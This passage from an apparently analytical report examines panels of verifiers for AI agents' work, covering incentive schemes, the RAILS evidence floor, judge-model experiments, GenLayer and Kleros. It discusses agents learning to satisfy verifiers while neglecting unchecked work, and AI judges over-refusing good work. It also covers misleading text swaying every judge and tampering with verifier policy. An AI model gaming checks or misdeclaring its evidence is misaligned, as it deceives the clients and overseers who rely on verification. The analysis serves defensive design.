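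If a check costs $2, a lone verifier needs a jackpot of at least $2,000 to break even. TrueBit's designers estimated that verification would add 500% to 5,000% to the cost of a task. Large jackpots also encourage fraud, because someone acting as both worker and verifier could submit a wrong answer and then report it. They might lose a deposit of 10 ether but win an expected jackpot of 1,000, gaining 990 for no useful work. The deposit therefore has to exceed the expected jackpot.

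An operator with its own registry can do this more easily, because it knows which jobs contain planted defects and can grade the verifiers directly. If 2% of jobs contain a planted defect, a verifier will meet about three in 150 jobs. A verifier that passes everything will miss all three, but an honest one that misses 20% of defects would miss all three less than 1% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues point out that planted errors catch lazy verifiers but not corrupt ones. A bribed verifier can build an excellent record by reporting every planted error, and pass bad work only on the jobs it was paid to approve.

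### Sealed verdicts

Sealing stops a verifier from saving effort by copying another's verdict. Each verifier combines its verdict with a secret random number, publishes a fingerprint of the two, and reveals both only after every verifier has published a fingerprint. Without the random number, anyone could fingerprint each of the few possible verdicts and look for a match. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for judges of AI benchmarks, who would commit to their verdicts before anyone learns their identities.

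Five verifiers that skip the check can still each submit a sealed pass. opML addresses this by making the answer determine who has to respond. The worker first publishes only a fingerprint of its result. Each verifier then calculates the result, takes a fingerprint of it combined with the verifier's own address, and must respond if that fingerprint, read as a number, falls below a threshold. A verifier that skipped the calculation doesn't know whether it has to respond, and is fined if it guesses wrong. If the threshold selects one verifier in ten and a check costs $2, the fine for wrongly staying silent must exceed $20 to make skipping the check unprofitable.

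This method works for long calculations with one exact answer. It would not work when the answer is only "pass" or "fail", because a verifier could guess "pass" and work out from the guess whether to respond. The method therefore suits a script that produces a full list of packages better than a language model that judges whether a repair is adequate.

### Deposits

A verifier can also post a deposit that it loses for a wrong verdict. The deposit may have to be surprisingly large, because an unchecked pass is usually right. Suppose 5% of jobs are defective and the operator rechecks 2% of verdicts at random. A verifier that passes everything then has only a one-in-a-thousand chance per job of being caught. An honest verifier that misses 20% of defects has a one-in-5,000 chance of losing the same deposit, so the deposit $D$ deters laziness only if

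$$\left(\frac{1}{1{,}000} - \frac{1}{5{,}000}\right) D > 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad D > 2{,}500 \text{ dollars}$$

At that level, honest mistakes cost a careful verifier an average of 50 cents per job, which its fee has to cover. With more rechecks or planted defects, a smaller deposit would be enough.

A convicted operator's deposit should not go to whoever decides the dispute. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that runs AI models, in which a committee reruns disputed work and can convict the operator by a majority of, for example, two-thirds. The service pays the committee part of the operator's deposit only if it convicts. This incentive is less dangerous when the committee tests whether two outputs match byte for byte, because others can repeat the test. If the committee judged quality, the same rule would reward false refusals.

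Someone also has to be able to tell which verdict was wrong. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) analyses deposits for companies that run AI models, and its basic model assumes an honest verifier and perfectly accurate audits. Zhao and colleagues argue that without a trusted party, payments can depend only on agreement among the verifiers. A simple reward for siding with the majority would have penalised Acme's package checker for being right. Their alternative combines planted errors with a payment rule that makes honest checking each verifier's best choice if the others are honest. The basic model for this alternative assumes that verifiers' observations are independent once the true answer is fixed, which is unrealistic for language models with shared blind spots.

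### Operator lets anyone challenge the result

Some designs appoint verifiers only after somebody objects. *Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes a protocol in which an agent posts a bond, does the task and publishes the result with its evidence. Anyone can challenge the result within a set period by posting a bond and showing the error. The network then selects one or more verifiers, who seal their rulings before revealing them. Others can challenge each ruling, which brings in a new verifier, until a result or ruling goes unchallenged for a full period. Whoever loses a challenge, including a verifier that ruled wrongly, loses a bond.

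Acme's package would suit this design, because anyone with access to the package list could prove the violation in minutes. One alert challenger would be enough, whereas a majority vote needs several. opML gives the example of ten checkers who each have a 50% chance of being malicious. If those chances are independent, at least one checker is honest 99.9% of the time. But an honest checker helps only if it does the check, and if checking is unprofitable, all ten may skip it for the same reason.

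Operator's answer is to make the bond large enough to attract challengers:

$$B > \frac{F}{P_e}$$

For a challenger to expect a profit, the bond $B$ must exceed $F/P_e$, where $F$ is the cost of proving an error and $P_e$ is the estimated probability that there is one. If proof costs $20 and 5% of results are wrong, the bond must exceed $400. If the threat of a challenge cuts that to 0.1%, the bond must exceed $20,000. The verifier's dilemma thus returns, because deterring errors removes challengers' reason to look for them. Shi and Joo suggest paying some challengers to investigate whether or not they expect a profit.

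Discouraging false challenges is expensive too. If a challenger must risk $100 of its own, the minimum bond in the 5% case rises from $400 to

$$\frac{20 + 0.95 \times 100}{0.05} = 2{,}300 \text{ dollars}$$

Shi and Joo's conclusion that honesty is the only rational choice for everyone depends on strong assumptions. All participants must try to maximise their expected gain, and at least one of them must be able to find and prove any error at a finite cost. A rival who wants the client's software to fail might be willing to lose a bond. The condition also compares the bond with the challenger's costs rather than with what the agent gains by cheating. If challengers catch only 30% of wrong results, a $500 bond costs a cheating agent $150 on average, which won't deter one that saves $200 by cutting corners. Shi and Joo also restrict the protocol to tasks whose errors are practical to prove,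 which excludes many disputes about quality.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which the client holds the right to challenge. This removes the need to find strangers with a motive to challenge, but the client has to notice the defect, and a poor client may be unable to afford the matching bond.

### One misleading input can sway every judge

Text can also mislead an AI judge that reads it, even when the verifier and its owner are honest. Every member of a RAILS panel reads the same envelope, so one misleading item can reach them all, and similar models are likely to respond to it similarly.

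Suppose a misleading item has a 30% chance of swaying any one judge. If it affected five judges independently, it would sway a majority 16% of the time. If it sways either all five or none, the figure is 30%, the same as for one judge. The real risk may be higher, because an attacker who knows which models will judge the work can prepare for them. Replacing one language model with a similar one offers little protection for the same reason.

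The evidence floor helps when the misleading text is in the agent's own report, as long as the judge declares that it relied on the report. But the text could also appear in material that a hardened machine has attested, because attestation confirms only where an item came from. An extra verifier is more useful if it works differently from the others. For example, a script that compares package lists can't misread instructions, and a test of the finished product doesn't depend on the agent's description of it.

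### Changes to the policy itself

Changing the rules may be easier than deceiving the panel. In RAILS, neither party can edit the verifier policy after signing, but the operator's thresholds, the registry and the reliability priors are outside the contract. If an operator raised the threshold $x_2$ from 0.4 to 0.6, a job with an exposure of 0.5 would get two verifiers instead of a full mesh, with no change to its contract. The contract should therefore include fingerprints of the operator's settings and the registry rules that apply to the job.

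Microsoft's *ADR 0029* (2026), a decision record for a toolkit that governs AI agents, shows how to protect rules of this kind. It concerns the rules that agents must follow, but the same methods would suit a verifier policy. The toolkit currently loads any policy file it can read, so anyone who can write to the right folder can change what governs every agent. The proposal, dated 29 May 2026, would replace this with several checks:

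- The publisher signs each policy package, and the signature covers a fingerprint of every file in it.
- Each organisation lists the publishers it trusts and the kinds of rule each may change. The list starts empty.
- A lockfile pins the exact contents of each approved package, so nobody can substitute a different version under the same name.
- A minimum version number stops an attacker from bringing back an old, weaker policy.
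- The organisation can revoke a package or a stolen key without waiting for the publisher.

The software also determines which rules a package affects, rather than relying on the publisher's description. No imported package can weaken an existing prohibition.

If any check fails, the policy does not load. A verifier mesh should also accept no work until it has a valid policy, because software that ran without one might run no verifiers, find no failures and release the money. But this rule lets an attacker stop every payment by damaging one file. The operator should hold the money rather than return it to the client, who could then profit from the damage. The operator should also keep a verified copy of the current policy ready to restore.

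The signatures don't determine who may edit the policy. Microsoft would let its planned editing tool prepare changes to the list of trusted publishers, but not apply them to a running system. A verifier policy could also require someone who earns nothing from completed payments to approve changes. The list has no signature yet, so its protection depends on the organisation's ordinary access controls. The toolkit would record the list's fingerprint at each startup, which makes tampering visible but doesn't prevent it.

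### Agents that learn to satisfy the panel

An agent can defeat a panel without forging, bribing or tampering, by learning what the verifiers check and neglecting the rest. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests may write code that handles the tested cases and little else. All the evidence is then genuine, and every verifier may be applying its rules correctly.

Track records can make this worse. Suppose a panel refuses 0.9% of good work and normally accepts 5.8% of defective work, like the five-member majority considered earlier. Agent A does good work 90% of the time. Agent B does good work only 80% of the time, but has learned to get 80% of its defective work accepted.

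| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Good jobs | 90% | 80% |
| Jobs the panel accepts | 89.8% | 95.3% |
| Defective jobs the panel accepts, as a share of all jobs | 0.6% | 16% |

Agent B has the better record, which in RAILS could also earn it lighter checks in future.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan recommend both rotation and adversarial testing against this problem. They admit that the protocol guarantees neither, so a market without them has no protection. Neither practice would help much if every test and every verifier overlooked the same thing.

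A better check is one the agent can't prepare for, such as asking the client a month later whether the fault came back. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes lowering an agent's reputation when its errors are discovered, even after the dispute period. The client might not recover its money, but an agent that wants future work would have a reason to care about what happens after the panel votes. The operator should keep these later results separate from the panel's verdicts, so it can see whether agents with high pass rates also have satisfied clients.

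### Who checks the verifiers?

Each of these remedies relies on another checker, such as an auditor, an arbiter or the person who plants the errors. Checking every checker would never end, so each design has to leave at least one unchecked.

TrueBit and opML settle a disagreement about a long computation by repeatedly narrowing it to a smaller part, until the dispute is about a step small enough for everyone to check. If each round halves the disputed part, a computation of a billion steps needs about 30 rounds to reach a single step. The blockchain then runs that step. TrueBit assumes that this final judgement is always correct, which is plausible for one step of arithmetic. A disagreement about whether a contract is well drafted can't be divided in a comparable way.

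Operator stops reviewing a ruling when nobody challenges it. The ruling may be right, or nobody may have thought it worth checking. Shi and Joo also allow disputes to move to a more secure system, whose own judges the parties must then trust. RAILS allows appeals and closes a case as "unverifiable" if they fail to resolve it. Beyond that, courts decide how much weight its records carry.

The cost of repeated checking can stay finite if each level examines only a sample. Suppose every level rechecks 5% of the previous level's cases, at ten times the cost per case. Each level then costs half as much as the one before, and the total never exceeds twice the cost of the original checks. But the extra levels add little if they repeat the same method, because they may all miss the same errors.

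A policy should therefore end each line of checking with something that doesn't depend on another verifier's opinion. On Acme's package question, that could be the package list, which both parties can read. A meter can measure the charger's wattage. No one will know whether the payments fault is gone until duplicate notifications reach Acme's payments service again, so part of the fee could stay on hold until then.

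## What have tests and deployments of multi-verifier designs shown?

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested RAILS by simulating AI judges, attacks and the exposure policy. All three simulations concern the admissibility floor, and none tests a panel of verifiers. Evidence about panels has to come from experiments that other researchers ran for other purposes, and from two blockchain services that already use panels to settle disputes.

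### Nine judges and one floor

The judge experiment used 180 invented jobs, built from 20 tasks and 48 scenarios. The designers decided in advance which jobs were defective. Every defective job came with a report of a fix that would address the stated fault, so a judge could not catch the defect by spotting a fix that made no sense.

Some defective jobs came with only the agent's own report, some with an attested log that named the failing tests, and some with an informal, unsigned note that revealed the defect. The remaining jobs were good work, included for comparison.

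Nine models from four companies judged the jobs in early June 2026. The designers picked every suitable model they could reach that week. Each model judged alone and also as one verifier inside RAILS, where it had to declare what class of evidence it relied on and lost its vote if that class was below the floor.

| Judge, deciding alone | Defective work accepted on a bare self-report | 95% confidence interval |
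|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 | 0% | |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30.0% | 18.2% to 43.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.3% | 30.7% to 57.7% |
| Mistral Large | 86.7% | 75.3% to 94.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 86.0% to 98.9% |

The ninth model, GPT-4.1, also accepted some defective work. The two Gemini models differ by more than 50 percentage points although they come from the same company, so a policy that specifies a vendor but not a model does little to determine how lenient the panel will be.

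The zeros at the top of the table are imprecise estimates. Even if all 48 scenarios had supplied a defective self-report, a judge that accepted none of them could still have a true acceptance rate of up to about 6%.

With the floor in place, the rate of false clears was zero for all nine models. This result doesn't depend on how the models behaved. The floor required attested evidence, and a bare self-report is never attested, so a verdict that honestly cited one as its evidence could not count. A one-line script that refused every job backed only by a self-report would have achieved the same rate.

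### Refusal, not detection

The matched pairs mentioned earlier show that the four strictest judges did not distinguish defective reports from good ones. In the 30 pairs, no judge accepted the good twins more often than the defective ones, and several accepted the defective ones slightly more often. A judge that accepted no defective twins therefore accepted no good ones either, which means it was rejecting every report of that kind.

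Strict judges also rejected other good work. The four with no false clears accepted only 41.7% to 50% of good jobs. Since they were rejecting the good twins, those they accepted must have come from elsewhere in the set, probably from jobs with stronger evidence. Every judge that accepted more than 70% of good work also accepted at least 43.3% of the defective self-reports.

The floor holds false clears at zero whichever model is judging, so its designers present it as a way to avoid this trade-off. But it also rejects good work that arrives with weak evidence, just as the strict judges did. Its advantage is that the parties choose how strict it is in the contract, rather than depending on a model that may behave differently after the next update.

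Better evidence made a larger difference than either the model or the floor. When the envelope held an attested log that listed the failing tests, all nine judges rejected every defective job. They included Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had accepted nearly all of those jobs based only on the agent's claims. This was an easy test because the log showed the problem directly. At Acme, the tests passed and the violation was elsewhere, which is harder to notice.

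In the jobs where only an informal note revealed the defect, Claude Opus 4.8 flagged all but one of the defects, while GPT-5.5 accepted half of the jobs, though it had refused every bare self-report. RAILS accepted none of them, but it closed them as "unverifiable" because the note was too weak to count as evidence. To make such notes count, an operator has to lower the minimum strength of evidence, which also admits forged notes.

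### A million simulated attacks

The second simulation generated about 1.23 million events in which somebody attacked the evidence rules in one of the three ways described earlier.

| Attack | Scale | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Passing off evidence as stronger than it is | About 1.1 million events | No payment below the floor |
| Misstating what a verifier relied on | 110,000 audit rounds | The audits always caught the verifier in the end |
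| Weakening the floor | 20,000 attempts | The software rejected all of them |

RAILS calls these conformance results rather than discoveries, which is fair because it defines an aggregator as software that doesn't pay out on evidence below the floor. A count of zero therefore shows that the programmers built what the specification describes. This is a useful test of the code, but it is little evidence of how often an attacker would succeed.

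The gap is clearest in the forgery runs. The designers varied the attacker's sophistication from 0 to 1 and set the share of forgeries caught to one minus that number. At a sophistication of 0.9, nine forgeries in ten went undetected, yet the number of floor violations stayed at zero. The simulation most likely counted violations by the class written on each item, so a forged item marked ATT would satisfy a floor of ATT. A buyer who had paid for work on the basis of a fake log would consider that a violation.

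The runs on weakened floors have a similar limit. The software refused to settle a contract below that contract's own floor, so if an agent's side has already persuaded the client to sign a weaker floor, the check will enforce the weaker one.

The detection times given earlier for dishonest verifiers are more informative. The median was 547 rounds at a 2% audit rate and 46 rounds at 40%. If a round is one job, a typical dishonest verifier went through about 11 audits at the lower rate and 18 at the higher one before the system caught it. Auditing twenty times as often made detection only about twelve times faster.

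These times also rest on the simulation's assumption that an audit can reveal a false declaration, which an audit of real verifiers may not.

### Where the 40.7% comes from

Requiring at least attested evidence (ATT) for every job is too strict for cheap jobs, which rarely come with it. In the third simulation, no jobs settled under this fixed floor. The designers then let the floor vary with exposure, so that small jobs could settle on evidence the agent had only signed. This raised the share of jobs that settled to 40.7%, while 99.9% of the money still needed attested evidence or better. The value of defective work that got through was about 940 times lower than with a permissive judge.

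These figures mostly follow from the assumed job values, the same logarithmic spread from 1 to 100,000 dollars described earlier. With that spread, the share of jobs worth less than $x$ dollars, and the share of the total money in those jobs, are

$$\text{jobs} = \frac{\ln x}{\ln 100{,}000}, \qquad \text{money} = \frac{x-1}{99{,}999}$$

A single cut-off that lets every job under $108 through would reproduce all three results. The first formula puts 40.7% of jobs below that cut-off, and the second puts 0.107% of the money there, which leaves 99.9% for the stricter floor. Dividing the total by the 0.107% gives a factor of about 930, close to the reported 940.

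The policy also leaves about 59% of jobs unsettled until somebody supplies better evidence. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much attestation costs, which the simulation doesn't cover.

The designers also convert false clears into dollars, in the terms a card network would use. Booking a loss of $200 for each defective job accepted, and taking Mistral Large as the sole judge, they put the loss at about $8,700 per 10,000 payments if 0.5% of jobs are defective, and at about $347,000 if 20% are. RAILS loses nothing at any rate. The calculation is a multiplication:

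$$10{,}000 \times 0.005 \times 0.867 \times 200 \approx 8{,}700$$

The loss without RAILS would also have been zero if one of the four strict judges had replaced Mistral Large. The comparison shows how much loss a floor prevents when an operator has picked a lenient judge.

### The panel itself went untested

Each of the nine models served as a single verifier behind a floor, so the published results don't compare one verifier with several, or compare different quorum rules, rotation schedules or ways of combining roles. They also don't cover scripts or human reviewers. All the jobs are synthetic, and the designers plan to add real completion reports, coding tasks and payment flows.

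The published rates don't show how often language models acting as judges leave the agent's report off their declared list, by accident or otherwise, though the whole design depends on that declaration. A judge that receives only a self-report has no stronger item to claim, so it loses nothing by being honest. Honesty is harder to rely on in a case like Acme's, where the AI judge could have kept its vote by leaving out the agent's report. An experiment could measure how often this happens.

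The designers have released their code, test data and the models' stored answers. Researchers could use the stored answers for a first test of quorum rules at almost no cost. Part of the result can already be calculated. Four of the nine judges accepted no defective self-reports, so a majority could accept one only if all five others did. GPT-5.4 mini accepted 30.0%, so the majority cannot have accepted more than that. The exact figure depends on how often the five lenient judges accepted the same jobs. A low figure would not show that the panel had detected defects, because the judges could not tell the twins apart.

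### Panels against single judges

The modern case for panels of AI judges began with *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), by Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at the AI company Cohere. They replaced one large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. Across three kinds of judging task and six datasets, the panel outperformed the large judge, showed less bias towards models from its members' own families, and cost less than a seventh as much.

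The judges in that study graded text, whereas a verifier of an agent has to work out what happened from a record of actions. The study's panel also had both more judges and more variety than the judge it replaced, so the results don't support using five copies of one model.

Gains in other studies have been smaller. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) cites ChatEval, a system in which several AI judges discuss an answer before scoring it. On one set of conversations, its rankings had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.57 with human rankings, compared with 0.52 for a single GPT-4 judge. If there were no ties, ChatEval put 78.5% of pairs of items in the same order as people did, and the single judge 76%. The gain may not carry over to panels with sealed verdicts, because ChatEval's judges see one another's arguments.

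The same survey also reports tests on code generation in which a judge that itself worked as an agent agreed almost perfectly with the majority of five human experts, while an ordinary language-model judge did worse. This suggests that it is worth improving the method of checking, perhaps before adding more votes.

In medicine, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) cites work by Bedi and colleagues in which a jury of three models exceeded the level of agreement among clinicians. The paper also warns that even advanced LLM judges can change their verdicts after small changes to the input, and cites a call to keep human judges for work that needs trained expertise.

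A panel can also perform worse than its best judge, as Kohli's did on three of four tasks, but an operator rarely knows in advance which judge is best.

One response is to choose judges separately for each item. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) compares such an on-demand jury with four kinds of fixed jury on tasks that include grading summaries. In grading completeness, the on-demand jury did significantly better than a plain average of all the judges, by a sizeable margin, but did not differ significantly from an average of the best few. In grading groundedness, or whether a text sticks to its source, it showed no advantage over any of the four fixed juries. Picking a few good judges once may therefore provide much of the benefit.

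### Judging what agents do

Two studies from 2026 come closer to a verifier's real work. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) collected 931 records of AI agents operating phone apps, drawn from six existing benchmarks and four agent models. For each record, a judge has to read a long sequence of screenshots, screen layouts and actions, and decide whether the agent succeeded. The study ran six judging methods on five underlying models. No method was consistently best, and accuracy depended heavily on both the method and the model. A registry that lists a verifier only by its model would therefore omit the judging method, which also has a large effect on accuracy. According to the study, a judge that misclassifies even 10 to 15% of the records can substantially reorder a ranking of agents, which matters if the ranking is used in an agent's track record.

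*AURA-Eval* (2026) tests whether agents act with proper awareness of risk, and uses five AI judges to assess the records of what they did. Individually, the judges matched the reference answers between 63.0% and 74.1% of the time. Their accuracy changed sharply with how far they agreed:

| How the five judges voted | Records | Best judge's accuracy | Weakest judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed | About 86 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
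| A majority agreed | 140 | 60.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 44.3% (GPT-4o) |
| Tied | 17 | 64.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | |

The figure of 86 is a reconstruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro led in both contested groups, and all five judges necessarily score the same when they agree, so Gemini must be the judge that scored 74.1% overall. If that percentage covers the same 243 records, about 86 of them must have been unanimous.

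On the unanimous records, the panel was no more accurate than any single judge, because all the judges gave the same answer. The other four judges were still useful because their agreement identified records on which the answer could be trusted. But the judges agreed on only about 35% of the records. On the remaining 157, even the best judge was right only about 61% of the time, so an operator would need another way to decide them.

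The 97.7% also comes from only 86 cases, two of them errors, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%. Kohli's unanimous judges were wrong 9.1% of the time on his main dataset, so an operator should measure how often unanimous verdicts are right on its own kind of work before using them to release money.

*JuryProbe* (2026) also separates agreement that deserves trust from agreement that doesn't. It studies panels that check factual claims without a reference text, where all the judges may miss the same falsified fact. It estimates when a shared "accept" is risky and sends those decisions to a check against outside sources. An equivalent rule in a verifier policy would require a script or test on high-risk questions even after a unanimous pass from a panel made up only of language models.

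*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies committees that accept a database query only if every judge approves it. It labels the queries by running them, so the labels don't depend on another judge's opinion. It also tracks how acceptance changes with committee size and which committees best catch the mistakes of a particular code-writing model. An operator could use the same method to choose a panel for a specific agent if the agent's work can be run.

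### GenLayer's growing panels

Some services already let panels settle disputes. GenLayer is a blockchain network whose programs can consult language models and web pages. Since two models may give different answers to the same question, the network can't simply require identical outputs, and it uses panels of AI validators instead. Its published rules fill in several of the blanks that RAILS leaves:

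- **Selection.** Validators stake tokens for the right to take part, as GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* explains. For each transaction the network draws five at random, according to GenLayer's *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism*, and a project can ask for more.
- **Voting.** One of the five, also chosen at random, acts as leader and proposes a result. The others run the task themselves and submit encrypted votes, which they reveal afterwards. A majority accepts the result.
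- **No majority.** The network can pass the task to a new leader or mark the transaction as undetermined.
- **Appeal.** Anyone can appeal within a set window by posting a bond. The number of validators doubles each round until a majority forms or every validator has taken part.

GenLayer justifies this design with Condorcet's jury theorem and says its validators run diverse models. But different models often share errors, and the diversity may not be guaranteed. According to a press report, *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer*, the network has 1,000 validators, and each consults a language model of its choice. If most choose the same model, a randomly drawn panel will usually have little variety.

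The meaning of a vote also depends on how the program's developer has validators compare their results. Validators can require an exact match, ask a language model whether the outputs meet criteria the developer wrote, or follow a procedure the developer designed. Loose criteria make agreement easy, so a majority of five validators can accept an answer that is wrong in a way the criteria don't cover.

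The rules for appeals leave an important point unclear. The general description says that an appeal goes to a fresh, larger set of validators, while GenLayer's *Appeals Process* says that new validators join the original group. The press report gives a total of 11 on a first appeal. To see how much the difference matters, suppose the first five wrongly accepted a defective job, each new validator independently catches 80% of defects, and any original members who stay keep their votes. The chance that a majority of the 11 then rejects the job is

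| First vote | Eleven new validators | Six new validators join the original five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 for accepting | 98.8% | 90.1% |
| 5 to 0 for accepting | 98.8% | 26.2% |

If the first panel was unanimous, all six newcomers must disagree with it to overturn the result. Original members might change their minds when they see a new evaluation, which would make a reversal more likely, but if appeals are meant to correct unanimous errors, excluding the original members would work better.

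The table is too optimistic about both versions if validators share blind spots. A unanimous mistake suggests that the defect is hard to see. Under the model of shared errors used earlier, with a correlation of 0.5, a defect that five verifiers have all missed has an 87% chance of getting past the next one as well:

$$\frac{0.2 + 5}{0.2 + 0.8 + 5} \approx 0.87$$

If validators tend to make the same mistake, doubling their number would mostly produce a larger majority for it. An appeal that uses a different method or new evidence has a better chance of correcting the mistake.

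Appeals also cost money. The appellant gets a reward if the appeal succeeds and may lose the bond if it fails. The network also charges processing fees, and the appeal may not go ahead if nobody covers them. Users can attach a tip to the original transaction to cover these fees, which would help a party that expects to be short of funds later. With 1,000 validators, a case that started with five would need eight doublings to reach them all, so few parties are likely to go that far.

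### Kleros's human jurors

Kleros, an arbitration service on Ethereum, uses a similar structure with human jurors. Jurors stake tokens, and the service draws them at random with odds proportional to their stakes. Cases commonly start with three jurors, who vote on the evidence the parties submit. A losing party can pay to appeal to a panel of twice the previous size plus one, so three jurors become seven and then 15.

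Drawing verifiers in proportion to their stake, as Algorand does, means that no one gains seats by registering under extra names, but it gives wealthy participants more seats. Someone who holds 20% of the staked tokens has about a 10% chance of controlling a panel of three. The chance falls to 3.3% for a panel of seven and 0.4% for a panel of 15.

Kleros pays jurors who vote with the final majority and takes tokens from those who don't. This gives jurors a reason to study the case if they expect the others to do the same and reach the right answer. It also gives them a reason to guess how the others will vote, and it penalises a lone dissenter who is right unless an appeal overturns the majority's decision.

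### Reversals are not an error rate

Neither service's procedure produces an independent record of mistakes. Both allow appeals, so an outsider could count how often a larger panel reverses a smaller one, but that count can be far from the true error rate. Suppose a service decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. If the losing parties appeal ten of the 50 and win eight, reversals are 0.8% of cases, while the error rate is 5%. Errors in small cases would be especially likely to go uncounted, because an appeal costs more than the amount in dispute. A reversal may also be wrong.

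Random rechecks like those in Gujarat would be a more direct test, because they don't depend on anybody complaining. GenLayer or Kleros could have specialists decide a random sample of closed cases without seeing the original rulings. Even a few hundred cases would help. If the specialists found 15 wrong decisions in 300, the estimated error rate would be 5%, plus or minus about 2.5 percentage points. In disputes about taste or quality, the specialists might disagree with each other, and the sample would then show how many cases had a clear answer.
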